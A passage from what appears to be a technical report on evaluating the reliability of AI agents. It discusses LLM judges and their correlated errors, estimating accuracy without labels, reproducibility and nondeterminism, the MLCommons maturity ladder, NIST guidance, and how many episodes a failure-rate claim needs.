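| Benchmark's program | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 201 |

Im's agents succeeded only 57% of the time. All four graders agreed with people more often than that, so the limit of 2 did not apply to them, but none of them reached it. The boundary check would save more labels than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the difference is uncertain because there are only 120 labels.

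Dorner and colleagues got similar results on a multiple-choice test and a chatbot benchmark. The gain exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and was often well below 2. Having the judge output its confidence as a probability helped somewhat. In earlier applications of prediction-powered inference to model evaluation, the gain rarely exceeded 1.5.

The limit tightens as agents improve. A judge that is right on 90% of episodes can save more than half the labels for an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, but not for one that succeeds 95% of the time. A judge that makes half as many errors as the agent can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of 4. Judging can be easier than doing the task, especially when the judge has a grading note that states the right result, and Dorner and colleagues name such tasks as an exception to their limit. But as agents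 become more reliable, their judges have to improve just as fast to keep saving the same share of labels.

Another way to try to get past the limit is to change how tasks are sampled. Dorner and colleagues considered dividing the tasks into groups and sampling from each, but in their tests using a judge still rarely gained more than a factor of 2 over human labels sampled in the same way. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lets evaluators use earlier verdicts to choose which models to compare next. The proof of the limit doesn't cover designs like this, but they don't necessarily save more.

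### Accuracy from agreement alone

With three graders, it is possible in principle to estimate how accurate each one is without any labels. Code a pass as +1 and a fail as −1, and write *Y* for the right verdict. A grader's verdict is *Y* × *E*, where *E* is +1 when the grader is right and −1 when it is wrong. If grader 1 is right with probability *a*₁, the average of *E*₁ is

*b*₁ = 2*a*₁ − 1

which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When two graders' verdicts are multiplied, *Y* appears twice and cancels out, because *Y*² is always 1. The average product is therefore the average of *E*₁ × *E*₂. If the graders make their errors independently, this equals *b*₁*b*₂.

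The average product can be calculated without knowing *Y*, because it is just the agreement rate on a different scale:

*c*₁₂ = 2 × (share of episodes on which graders 1 and 2 agree) − 1 = *b*₁*b*₂

Three graders give three such equations, and combining them leaves one unknown:

*c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃ = (*b*₁*b*₂)(*b*₁*b*₃) / (*b*₂*b*₃) = *b*₁²

so *b*₁ = √(*c*₁₂*c*₁₃ / *c*₂₃).

We can check this with three graders whose accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that *b* is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. Graders 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of episodes. The other pairs agree on 66% and 62%. This gives *c*₁₂ = 0.48, *c*₁₃ = 0.32 and *c*₂₃ = 0.24. Then *b*₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which matches the accuracy of 0.9 we assumed for grader 1.

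The derivation assumes that the graders' errors are independent and that each grader is equally accurate on good and bad episodes. It also assumes that the graders are better than chance, because graders that are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as graders that are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

Im's main judge clearly fails the requirement of equal accuracy on good and bad episodes. Three judges with its sensitivity and specificity would agree with each other on 90% of those episodes because they pass nearly everything, even if their errors were otherwise independent. The formula would put their accuracy at 95%, when it is 58%. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method avoids this problem by estimating separate error rates for good and bad episodes. It estimates the right verdict for each episode from the graders' votes, uses these verdicts to estimate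 each grader's error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. However, it normally still assumes that the graders' errors are independent.

### What shared errors do to the estimate

Suppose graders 2 and 3 in the example come from the same company and often misread the policy in the same way. Their accuracies are still 80% and 70%, but they now agree on 80% of episodes instead of 62%. Grader 1's errors remain independent of theirs.

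| Grader | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when graders 2 and 3 share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best grader now looks like the worst, because it disagrees with two graders that agree with each other. If all three were copies of one judge, they would always agree, and the formula would give each an accuracy of 100%.

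Im's data allow a test of the formula on real agents. Over all 2,160 episodes, the judge agreed with the benchmark's program on 56.2%, the program with the boundary check on 76.1%, and the judge with the boundary check on 78.2%. From these rates, the formula estimates the program's accuracy at 67%, the judge's at 68% and the boundary check's at 127%. They agreed with the human labels 82%, 58% and 77% of the time. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it is at least clear that the formula's assumptions are wrong here. The boundary check uses the same gold answers as the program and wrongly passes many of the same episodes as the judge, so its errors are not independent of either.

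### How often language models share errors

A common way to reduce shared errors is to use judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. The errors of more accurate judges may therefore be less independent.

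Later studies found similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly. Pass-or-fail grading has the further disadvantage that two graders that are both wrong always agree, because there are only two possible verdicts.

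Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this costs a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.39, this comes to 2.2. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel scored 72.0%, its best member 71.8%, and Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, the Dawid–Skene method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap.

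People often disagree about these sentence pairs too, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings that most models prefer. None of these three studies tested agents, but Sun and colleagues found that strong judges of computer-use agents tend to fail on the same episodes, which suggests that the same problem arises with agents.

Choosing judges from different families probably helps less than choosing accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the probability that two models both accept a false claim as

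*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates at which each accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. When they read the verdicts of 15 open-weight models from the models' internal activity, pairing models across families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity it rose slightly.

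### What consistency can still show

Errors that judges share usually cannot be detected without labels. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that judges' scores, and the differences between them, cannot reveal an error common to all the judges unless the evaluator adds an outside reference or further assumptions. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) bases its estimator on one such assumption, that a single hidden factor accounts for all the judges' shared errors, but describes this assumption as "load-bearing and untestable".

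Contradictions are an exception, because a model that accepts two opposite claims must be wrong about one. Gorbett and colleagues give two models pairs of such claims, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". The fraction of pairs for which both models accept both claims is a lower bound on how often they accept the same false claim. An evaluator could likewise ask two judges, in separate prompts, whether the policy allowed a cancellation and whether the policy prohibited it.

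The guarantee works only in one direction, because judges can be wrong without any contradiction. Two judges that both reject the true claim and accept the false one are consistent, as was the agent in the previous section that cancelled only what the policy forbade. A judge trained to answer such pairs consistently would also rarely contradict itself, even if the training had not made it more accurate.

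Other consistency signals only correlate with accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback* (Chen, Yin and Tsang, 2025) proposes the *CAI ratio* (consistent and inconsistent), which is the number of consistent items divided by the number of inconsistent ones. A small "student" model gives each text the label of the examples it most resembles. The language model labels the text twice, once alone and once with the student's label as context. An item counts as consistent only if all three labels match, so a ratio of 4 means agreement on 80% of items.

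They tested four older models on ten text-classification datasets. Each model's ratio correlated with its accuracy across datasets, with coefficients from 0.72 to 0.93. This mainly shows that the ratio can be used to distinguish easy datasets from hard ones. The evidence that it helps in choosing between models is much weaker. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest ratio on all ten datasets but was the most accurate model on only six, so choosing by ratio was no better than always choosing Gemini. On one dataset, Gemini was 7.8 points less accurate than the best model.

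The method also needs some labelled examples for the student, equal to 5% of the data. It would work poorly on the airline tasks because two cancellation requests can have almost identical wording even when the policy allows one and forbids the other. A student that relies on resemblance would tend to give both the same verdict.

Agreement between graders is more useful for deciding which episodes people should label. Im chose the 120 labelled episodes partly by how the graders had disagreed, and used weighting to correct for this. Suppose two graders agree on half of an agent's episodes, and the agent succeeds in 95% of those and 50% of the rest. With 100 labels spread at random, the standard error of the overall success rate is 4.5 points. With 30 labels on the episodes where the graders agree and 70 on the others, it falls to 3.6 points. Labelling none of the episodes where the graders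 agree would miss the errors they share.

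## What makes a reliability score reproducible

Suppose a company reports that its support agent has a pass^8 of 0.60, and another team wants to check the figure. The team could try to confirm any of three claims:

- *Re-scoring*: grading the same traces again gives the same score.
- *Re-running*: running the same agent on the same tasks again gives a score within the stated margin of error.
- *Replication*: a team that writes its own tasks reaches the same conclusion, for example that this agent is more reliable than a rival.

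| Claim | What the other team needs | What a proprietary judge prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | The traces, the answer keys and the grader | Applying the same grader once its maker changes or withdraws it |
| Re-running | All of that, plus the agent, the user simulator, the tools and the starting data | Telling a change in the agent from a change in the judge |
| Replication | A precise definition of success | Very little, and using a different grader makes the test stronger |

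Publishing the judge's verdicts lets other teams recompute pass^8, but it doesn't let them grade a new agent by the same standard. The choice of judge can also change the score a great deal. On the 120 labelled episodes in Im's study, the pass rate would be 85% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 57% with GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol without notice, an unchanged agent would seem to have become much worse. Evaluators who had kept the old traces could find the reason by grading them with the new judge.

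### What changes between runs

Companies sometimes withdraw models that studies have used. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models in the original τ-bench study, in October 2025, 16 months after the benchmark came out, so outsiders can no longer re-run that part of the study. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) considered using the model in *Lost in Simulation*, but Anthropic had already retired it.

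Other changes happen without an announcement. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe how Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version on the day the newer version was released and kept the old name. Evaluations before and after that day appear to test the same model but do not. DeepSeek had published the original weights, so a team with enough hardware could still run the old version, which is impossible with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kapoor and colleagues also found that OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, could by default serve a model at 4-bit precision on one call and 8-bit on the next.

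Some failures have nothing to do with the agent's ability. If a provider refuses a request because it has received too many, and the agent's software does not retry, the grader records a failed task. Such refusals lower pass^k especially, because one failed run makes the whole set of *k* runs count as a failure.

Scores can also change because the tools change. ToolBench, which Qin and colleagues released in 2023, let agents call more than 16,000 real web services, and scores changed as services broke or disappeared. In 2024 Guo and colleagues released StableToolBench, which stored earlier replies and used GPT-4 to generate plausible ones for calls that had no stored reply. The tools became more stable, but the benchmark now relied on GPT-4, a proprietary model, both to generate replies and to grade results.

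Designers now more often write tools as ordinary code that acts on a resettable database, as in τ²-bench, or host their own copies of websites, as in WebArena. Evaluators can replay old calls to such tools, as Gurram did. Tasks on the live web do not allow such replay, and some stop working when websites change, as in OSWorld. Evaluators can re-score a run if they save every page the agent opens, but a new run may open different pages.

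### When a model plays the customer

The grader in τ-bench is a program, but re-running the benchmark still requires a language model to play the customer, and evaluators usually choose a proprietary one. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. They ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each model:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
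|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The largest gap between simulated customers is nearly nine points, about three times its standard error, so it is probably not just noise. A more capable model may play the customer more clearly, or the newest model may have been trained on these public tasks, and the study cannot separate the two explanations. In either case, two teams' scores are not directly comparable if they used different simulated customers. Kimi-K2-Thinking has public weights and gave a result between the others, so an open-weight customer seems a reasonable choice for a benchmark that has to last.

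Using the same simulated customer makes scores easier to repeat, but real customers may behave differently. To test this, Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The gap between success rates with human and simulated customers averaged 15.1 points across the difficulty levels.

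The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. The agent can occasionally solve some tasks that it failed five times in a row, so it would probably have succeeded more often in another five simulated runs too. This does not explain why its success rate fell from 60% in simulation to 39.0% with people on moderately difficult tasks, although each difficulty level had only three tasks.

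The simulated customer also represented some groups better than others. These are the results for participants aged 18 to 34:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
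| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant. All groups had the same pool of tasks, so task selection is unlikely to explain the difference between the two US groups.

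An agent can have a lower success rate with people than with simulated customers without performing worse, because customers can also cause failures. If a participant forgets one of the requests in the instructions, the final database will not match the answer key, even if the agent did everything the participant asked. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the customer alone for 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Better graders would not make the simulated customers more realistic, and Caban points out that graders can agree perfectly about conversations that misrepresent real users.

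Researchers have more recently tried to make simulated customers resemble particular groups of real ones. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compared several methods on τ²-bench, where the success rate with real users was 61%. Its own method came closest to the real mix of agent failures when a GPT or Gemini model played the customer, but with a Llama model, the baseline that used none of the methods came closest to the real success rate. A simulator can therefore reproduce how often an agent fails without reproducing how it fails, or the reverse.

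### Why runs differ at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks one other than the highest-scoring token. Even at temperature zero, where it always picks the highest-scoring token, the same prompt can produce different text. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

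Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains the cause. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control, so the same request can give different results. Thinking Machines rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, because the same calculation with the same batch size gives exactly the same result every time.

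The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the top token when two tokens have almost equal scores. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the same text through a small Qwen model both alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two best scores were nearly tied. If changes occurred independently at that rate, a 1,000-token output would have an 85% chance of containing at least one.

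One changed token can lead an agent to take a different action. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the same coding agent at temperature zero that were identical for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with a plan to "search" for a piece of code and the other with a plan to "check" it. The first run then searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the problem.

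A quick test can miss the effect of batch size. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's measurements, batch size made no difference for sequences of 512 tokens, but for sequences of 384 tokens, a batch of eight slightly changed the gap between the two highest scores at more than half of the steps.

Hardware also affects reproducibility. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a small reasoning model at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about nine points across the combinations. The variation disappeared when they used 32-bit numbers instead of a common 16-bit format. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was only about one point even in the 16-bit format.

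Teams that run a model on their own machines can prevent most of this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) tested a mode of the serving software SGLang that keeps the order of additions fixed. Across 50 trials, each test produced only one distinct output in this mode, compared with up to 18 in the normal mode. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty estimate that inference takes about twice as long with such methods. Users of a proprietary model cannot turn on such methods themselves.

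Fixed outputs are desirable for a judge but not for the agent under test, because customers will experience the agent's variation and a reliability score is supposed to include it. Setting the temperature to zero can also change how well the agent performs. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

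### How many runs are enough

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two agent scaffolds and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and temperature zero did not make the scores noticeably steadier. An improvement of two or three points between single runs can therefore be due to chance alone.

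The number of runs that each of two agents needs is approximately

*n* = 15.7 × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the benchmark score between runs and Δ is the true difference that the evaluator wants to detect. The factor 15.7 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The median σ in the study was 1.5 points. A benchmark with fewer tasks has a larger σ, because there are fewer results to average. If individual tasks varied just as much from run to run, σ would be about 6.6 points on the 26 clean airline tasks of τ-bench.

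| Difference to detect | Runs per agent, 500 tasks | Runs per agent, 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | about 680 |
| 2 points | 9 | about 170 |
| 5 points | 2 | about 28 |
| 10 points | 1 | about 7 |

Rabanser and colleagues ran the 26 airline tasks five times, which would be enough to detect a difference in accuracy of about 12 points. All these figures are for differences on the same fixed tasks. Whether a difference would also hold on other tasks depends mainly on how many tasks were tested.

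Verdicts on individual tasks are less stable than averages. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of the same coding model at temperature zero and found that 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tested agents on business software reset to the same state before each run, one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679. If a failed task passes when a developer reruns it once after changing a prompt, the pass is therefore very weak evidence that the change helped.

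### Open-weight judges

An evaluator can store an open-weight judge with its prompt and settings, and run it with a fixed order of floating-point additions. Other teams can then get the same verdicts years later if they keep the software and use compatible hardware. They can also investigate why the judge reached a verdict, knowing that the model has not changed.

Its verdicts may still be wrong. A stored judge that passes the forbidden cancellation will pass it every time. The studies in earlier sections allow three comparisons between open-weight and proprietary judges of agents:

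| Test | Open-weight judge | Proprietary judges |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues: did a computer-use agent succeed? | Their larger trained judge, 85.6% correct | Claude Opus 4.8, 89.7% correct |
| Dev and colleagues: edited traces of harmful requests | Llama 4 Maverick, 29 of 32 correct | GPT-4o, 29 of 32; Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 26 of 32 |
| Do and colleagues: did a coding agent read the right files? | DeepSeek-V3.2, kappa −0.01 | Gemini 3 Flash, kappa 0.85; Claude Sonnet 4.5, kappa 0.08 |

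In Sun and colleagues' test, by far the largest of the three, the open-weight judge made about 40% more errors than the best proprietary judge. In the other two tests, proprietary judges differed from each other as much, or nearly as much, as they differed from open-weight judges. An evaluator therefore has to test any judge, open-weight or proprietary, on the kind of episode it will score.

For a benchmark that has to last, a stored judge can be a better choice than a somewhat more accurate proprietary one. People can measure a judge's bias by labelling a sample of an agent's episodes. If the judge is stored, that measurement stays valid for those episodes, and anyone can repeat it. The evaluator may have to measure a proprietary judge's bias again after every update, and the company may not announce its updates. A new agent needs its own labels with either kind of judge.

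### A release that others can re-score

A release that allows others to re-score the results, and to re-run them as far as possible, would contain:

- the tasks, starting databases and answer keys, with version numbers;
- the code for the tools, the grader and the agent's surrounding software, with the exact version of every library;
- for each model, its dated version, its host, its settings and the dates of the runs;
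- every prompt, including those of the simulated customer and the judge;
- every trace, with tool replies and error messages;
- every grader's verdict, and each annotator's label from before any discussion;
- a script that computes the published numbers from these files.

The full traces matter most, because other people may want to check things the original team did not think of. Gurram's validator, for example, could check old traces fully only where someone had kept the tool logs. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing an agent from τ-bench's official code before they found in their logs that its built-in examples included some of the test tasks, a leak they would not have found from the scores alone. They discarded the results.

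Publishing the formulas helps too. Four readers independently told Princeton University's team about the error in its outcome consistency measure. Correcting an error like this requires only the stored pass/fail results, so nobody has to rerun the agents.

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard provides shared infrastructure for much of this. A single program runs agents on nine benchmarks, records every model call and tracks the cost. It can use hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours. The team publishes the full traces encrypted, with a decryption script, to keep automated scrapers from collecting the test tasks.

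An agent's score can depend substantially on how it is graded. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code software at 77.8% on CORE-Bench with automatic grading and 95.5% with manual grading. Correcting the grading therefore accounts for about 18 points of the model's rise from 42% to 95%, and most of the rest probably came from the change of software.

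Even this project relies partly on a proprietary judge. Each benchmark's own grader produces the accuracy scores, but Kapoor and colleagues used GPT-5 to search the traces for shortcuts and broken instructions. In samples from three benchmarks, people confirmed between 87% and 100% of the cases it flagged. The researchers did not measure how many cases it missed. Other teams can search the same traces with a different judge, but they won't be able to repeat this search exactly once OpenAI withdraws GPT-5.

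The first 21,730 episodes, with nine models, cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. Even so, the team could afford only one run for most combinations of agent and benchmark. Other teams can re-score those results, but the results have no margin of error to compare a new run against.

Costs also vary widely between models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports a cost of $2,829 for a single GAIA run on a frontier model, before any savings from caching. Five runs under each of four conditions would cost about $57,000. Having people label all 3,300 of the resulting episodes, at 20 minutes each and $50 an hour, would cost roughly the same, so for the most expensive agents, cheaper grading can remove only about half of the total cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cost $178 per run on the leaderboard, the same 20 runs would cost about $3,600.

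The leaderboard now covers 26,597 episodes, but Princeton has stopped adding new models to it while the team works on measuring reliability. Anyone who wants a comparable score for a newer model has to run the public code and pay for the model calls.

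## What would make a reliability benchmark authoritative

A benchmark is *authoritative* for a decision if people who did not build it can justifiably base that decision on it. Suppose a shop is deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds without a person's approval. The agent has a pass^8 of 0.90 on a public benchmark, and other teams have reproduced that score. The shop still doesn't know whether the tasks resemble its own customers' requests, whether the grader would detect a refund that the policy forbids, or whether there were enough tasks to reveal a rare failure.

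A popular benchmark isn't necessarily authoritative. SWE-bench Verified was one of the best-known coding benchmarks when OpenAI found serious faults in at least 16% of its tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks in general. A test that a government body funds or requires isn't necessarily authoritative either, because its verdicts will be only as accurate as its tasks and grader.

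A benchmark's authority also depends on the decision it is used to make. A benchmark with 50 tasks may be large enough to rule out an agent that fails half of them, but far too small to show that another agent will pay a forbidden refund less than 1% of the time.

### The MLCommons maturity ladder

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that produces AI benchmarks, has tried to design one for this kind of decision. In 2025 it co-hosted a summit on agent reliability, which 34 organisations attended. MLCommons asked its community to imagine deciding whether to launch an agent in 2026 that could place an order or issue a refund, and to say which evaluations they would need.

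A first proposal, *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It distinguishes *research benchmarks*, which people build to study or improve models, from *product benchmarks*, which people use to judge how reliable an agent is for a particular purpose. Because product benchmarks are expensive and there are thousands of tasks to cover, MLCommons plans to build one only after agents have done well on a research benchmark for the same task. It would then add tests for each level once some agent has reached the level below.

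| Level | What the agent must do | Example for an airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, research grade | Do well on a research benchmark | Score highly on τ-bench |
| R1, capable | Act correctly in usual circumstances | Book London when asked for London, not Paris |
| R2, bounded | Keep to its intended tasks | Decline to book concert tickets |
| R3, confidential | Protect private data | Not reveal which flight a customer's ex-girlfriend has booked |
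| R3, controlled | Consult the user and get consent | Ask before charging a stored card |
| R3, robust | Handle unusual cases, errors and ambiguity | Ask whether "Portland" means Maine or Oregon |
| R4, secure | Resist attacks and misuse | Ignore an instruction to sell first-class tickets for $1 |
| R5, reliable | Be predictable, explain itself truthfully, ignore irrelevant facts | Upgrade men and women at the same rate |

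This order saves work for benchmark builders, but a shop faces the risks in a different order. Customers can lie to a refund agent on its first day, so the shop needs evidence about R4 before launch.

R5 also makes the contestable choice that if a customer would accept either a premium or a basic ticket, the airline's agent should book the premium one, because the agent works for the airline. An airline could rely on a score that rewards this, but a customer should not take it as evidence that the agent will find a good deal.

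McGregor and colleagues applied the R0 test to four tasks. For airline bookings, retail orders and phone support, they took pass^4 from τ-bench's public leaderboard and concluded that no agent was good enough to justify an R1 benchmark. They thought agents might be good enough at the fourth task, running a simulated vending-machine business in Vending-Bench, where the agent orders stock and sets prices. That judgement is rough, because they measured profit against an arbitrary target of $10,000 and even the best models' results vary greatly between runs. The ladder has no numerical threshold for moving from R0 to R1.

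They also argue that a research benchmark can safely show that agents are incapable, though not that they are capable. The faulty tasks in τ-bench's airline set are a counterexample, because they can make an agent that handles bookings well look unready for R1. Holding back a good agent usually does less harm than approving a bad one, but research benchmarks still need an audit before anyone uses them to reject agents.

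In December 2025, McGregor and colleagues knew of no benchmark that met MLCommons's standards above level R0. They left measurement methods to later versions, so the standards do not yet specify a grader. However, R1 tests should be unambiguous and not depend on anyone's unstated preferences, which favours using programs as graders.

MLCommons does not appear to have released a later version by December 2026. The scores on its public page for the ladder are fictional examples. A newer MLCommons benchmark for agents, which Xu describes on the blog of the software company Workato, mainly measures how fast computer systems can serve agents.

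### Official guidance on graders and reliability

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked on general practices instead of a particular benchmark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft gives voluntary guidance on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST appears not to have finalised it. In early December, NIST's list of announcements included two companion reports, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final AI 800-2. The list is incomplete, though, since it also omits the draft.

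Government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance in July that builds on the NIST draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this advice on graders:

- validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample;
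- weigh the use of a judge whose verdicts vary against that of a rule-based program;
- consider several judges, agreement statistics and prediction-powered inference;
- keep the judge's logs as well as those of the model under test.

The guidance also warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily. It sets no minimum accuracy for a judge, so an evaluator could follow it, find that the judge misses most forbidden actions, and publish the scores anyway. Using several judges helps little if they make the same errors. The guidance mainly covers models that answer questions. For agents, it refers evaluators to other work, including the reliability measures of Rabanser and colleagues and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

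NIST is developing its own LLM judges. In webinar slides from April, NIST (2026) presented "measurement probes" for agents, in which a judge with strict rubrics compares each claim an agent makes with the source it cites. This is comparatively easy for a judge because the cited text serves as a reference.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to treat reliability as a goal of evaluation alongside capability. It notes that NIST's framework for managing AI risk already makes "valid and reliable" the foundation of trustworthy AI. It recommends the repeated runs, altered conditions and confidence ratings that Rabanser and colleagues used, and asks evaluators to report the worst failures as well as the average. It also says that claims about an agent should state whether a person will supervise it. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough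 to assist an employee who checks its work, but not to act alone.

The comment also states that the tools for all this already exist, but that is least true of safety, which the Princeton researchers themselves measured with an LLM judge.

International standards, such as the ISO/IEC 42119 series on AI testing and assurance, are more general still. MLCommons, which contributes to the series, expects such standards to set objectives that benchmarks then turn into measurements. It cites car-safety ratings as a precedent, because the share of five-star cars in one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86% over several decades. This suggests that manufacturers will design for a respected test, but it does not show that drivers became safer. It is also unclear how well evaluations of agents before deployment predict performance and risk afterwards, which NIST lists as an open research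 problem.

### How many episodes a claim needs

For a claim that failures are rare, the minimum evidence is easy to calculate. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent episodes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*.

After 300 episodes without a failure, an evaluator can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 1%. McGregor and colleagues illustrate R1 with an imagined finding that customers book successfully 99.9% of the time. Supporting that claim would take at least 3,000 episodes without a failure.

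The episodes must be independent, so repeating a few tasks until there are 300 runs is not enough. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, repeating a task adds no information about the rest. In that case, 60 tasks with five runs each support a bound of 5%, not 1%. An agent that passed all 50 of τ²-bench's airline tasks, however many times, might still fail about 6% of similar requests.

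Only episodes in which the failure could occur count towards *n*. An agent cannot pay a forbidden refund to a customer who is entitled to one. If a fifth of 300 test requests are for forbidden refunds, only 60 episodes count, and the bound is again 5%.

A standard of no failures in 300 episodes also rejects many good agents. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would pass only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few failures. The numerator of the bound rises from 3 to 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three, so an agent that fails three times needs about 780 episodes to support a claim that its failure rate is at most 1%.

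The number of episodes must be fixed in advance and every attempt reported, or a company could keep testing until it got a run with no failures. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 episodes in a row. Over five attempts, it has a 22% chance of doing so at least once.

### When the grader misses failures

All these figures assume that the grader notices every failure. If it detects only a share *s* of them, the observed failure rate is *s* × *p*, and the bound becomes

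*p* ≤ 3 / (*s* × *n*).

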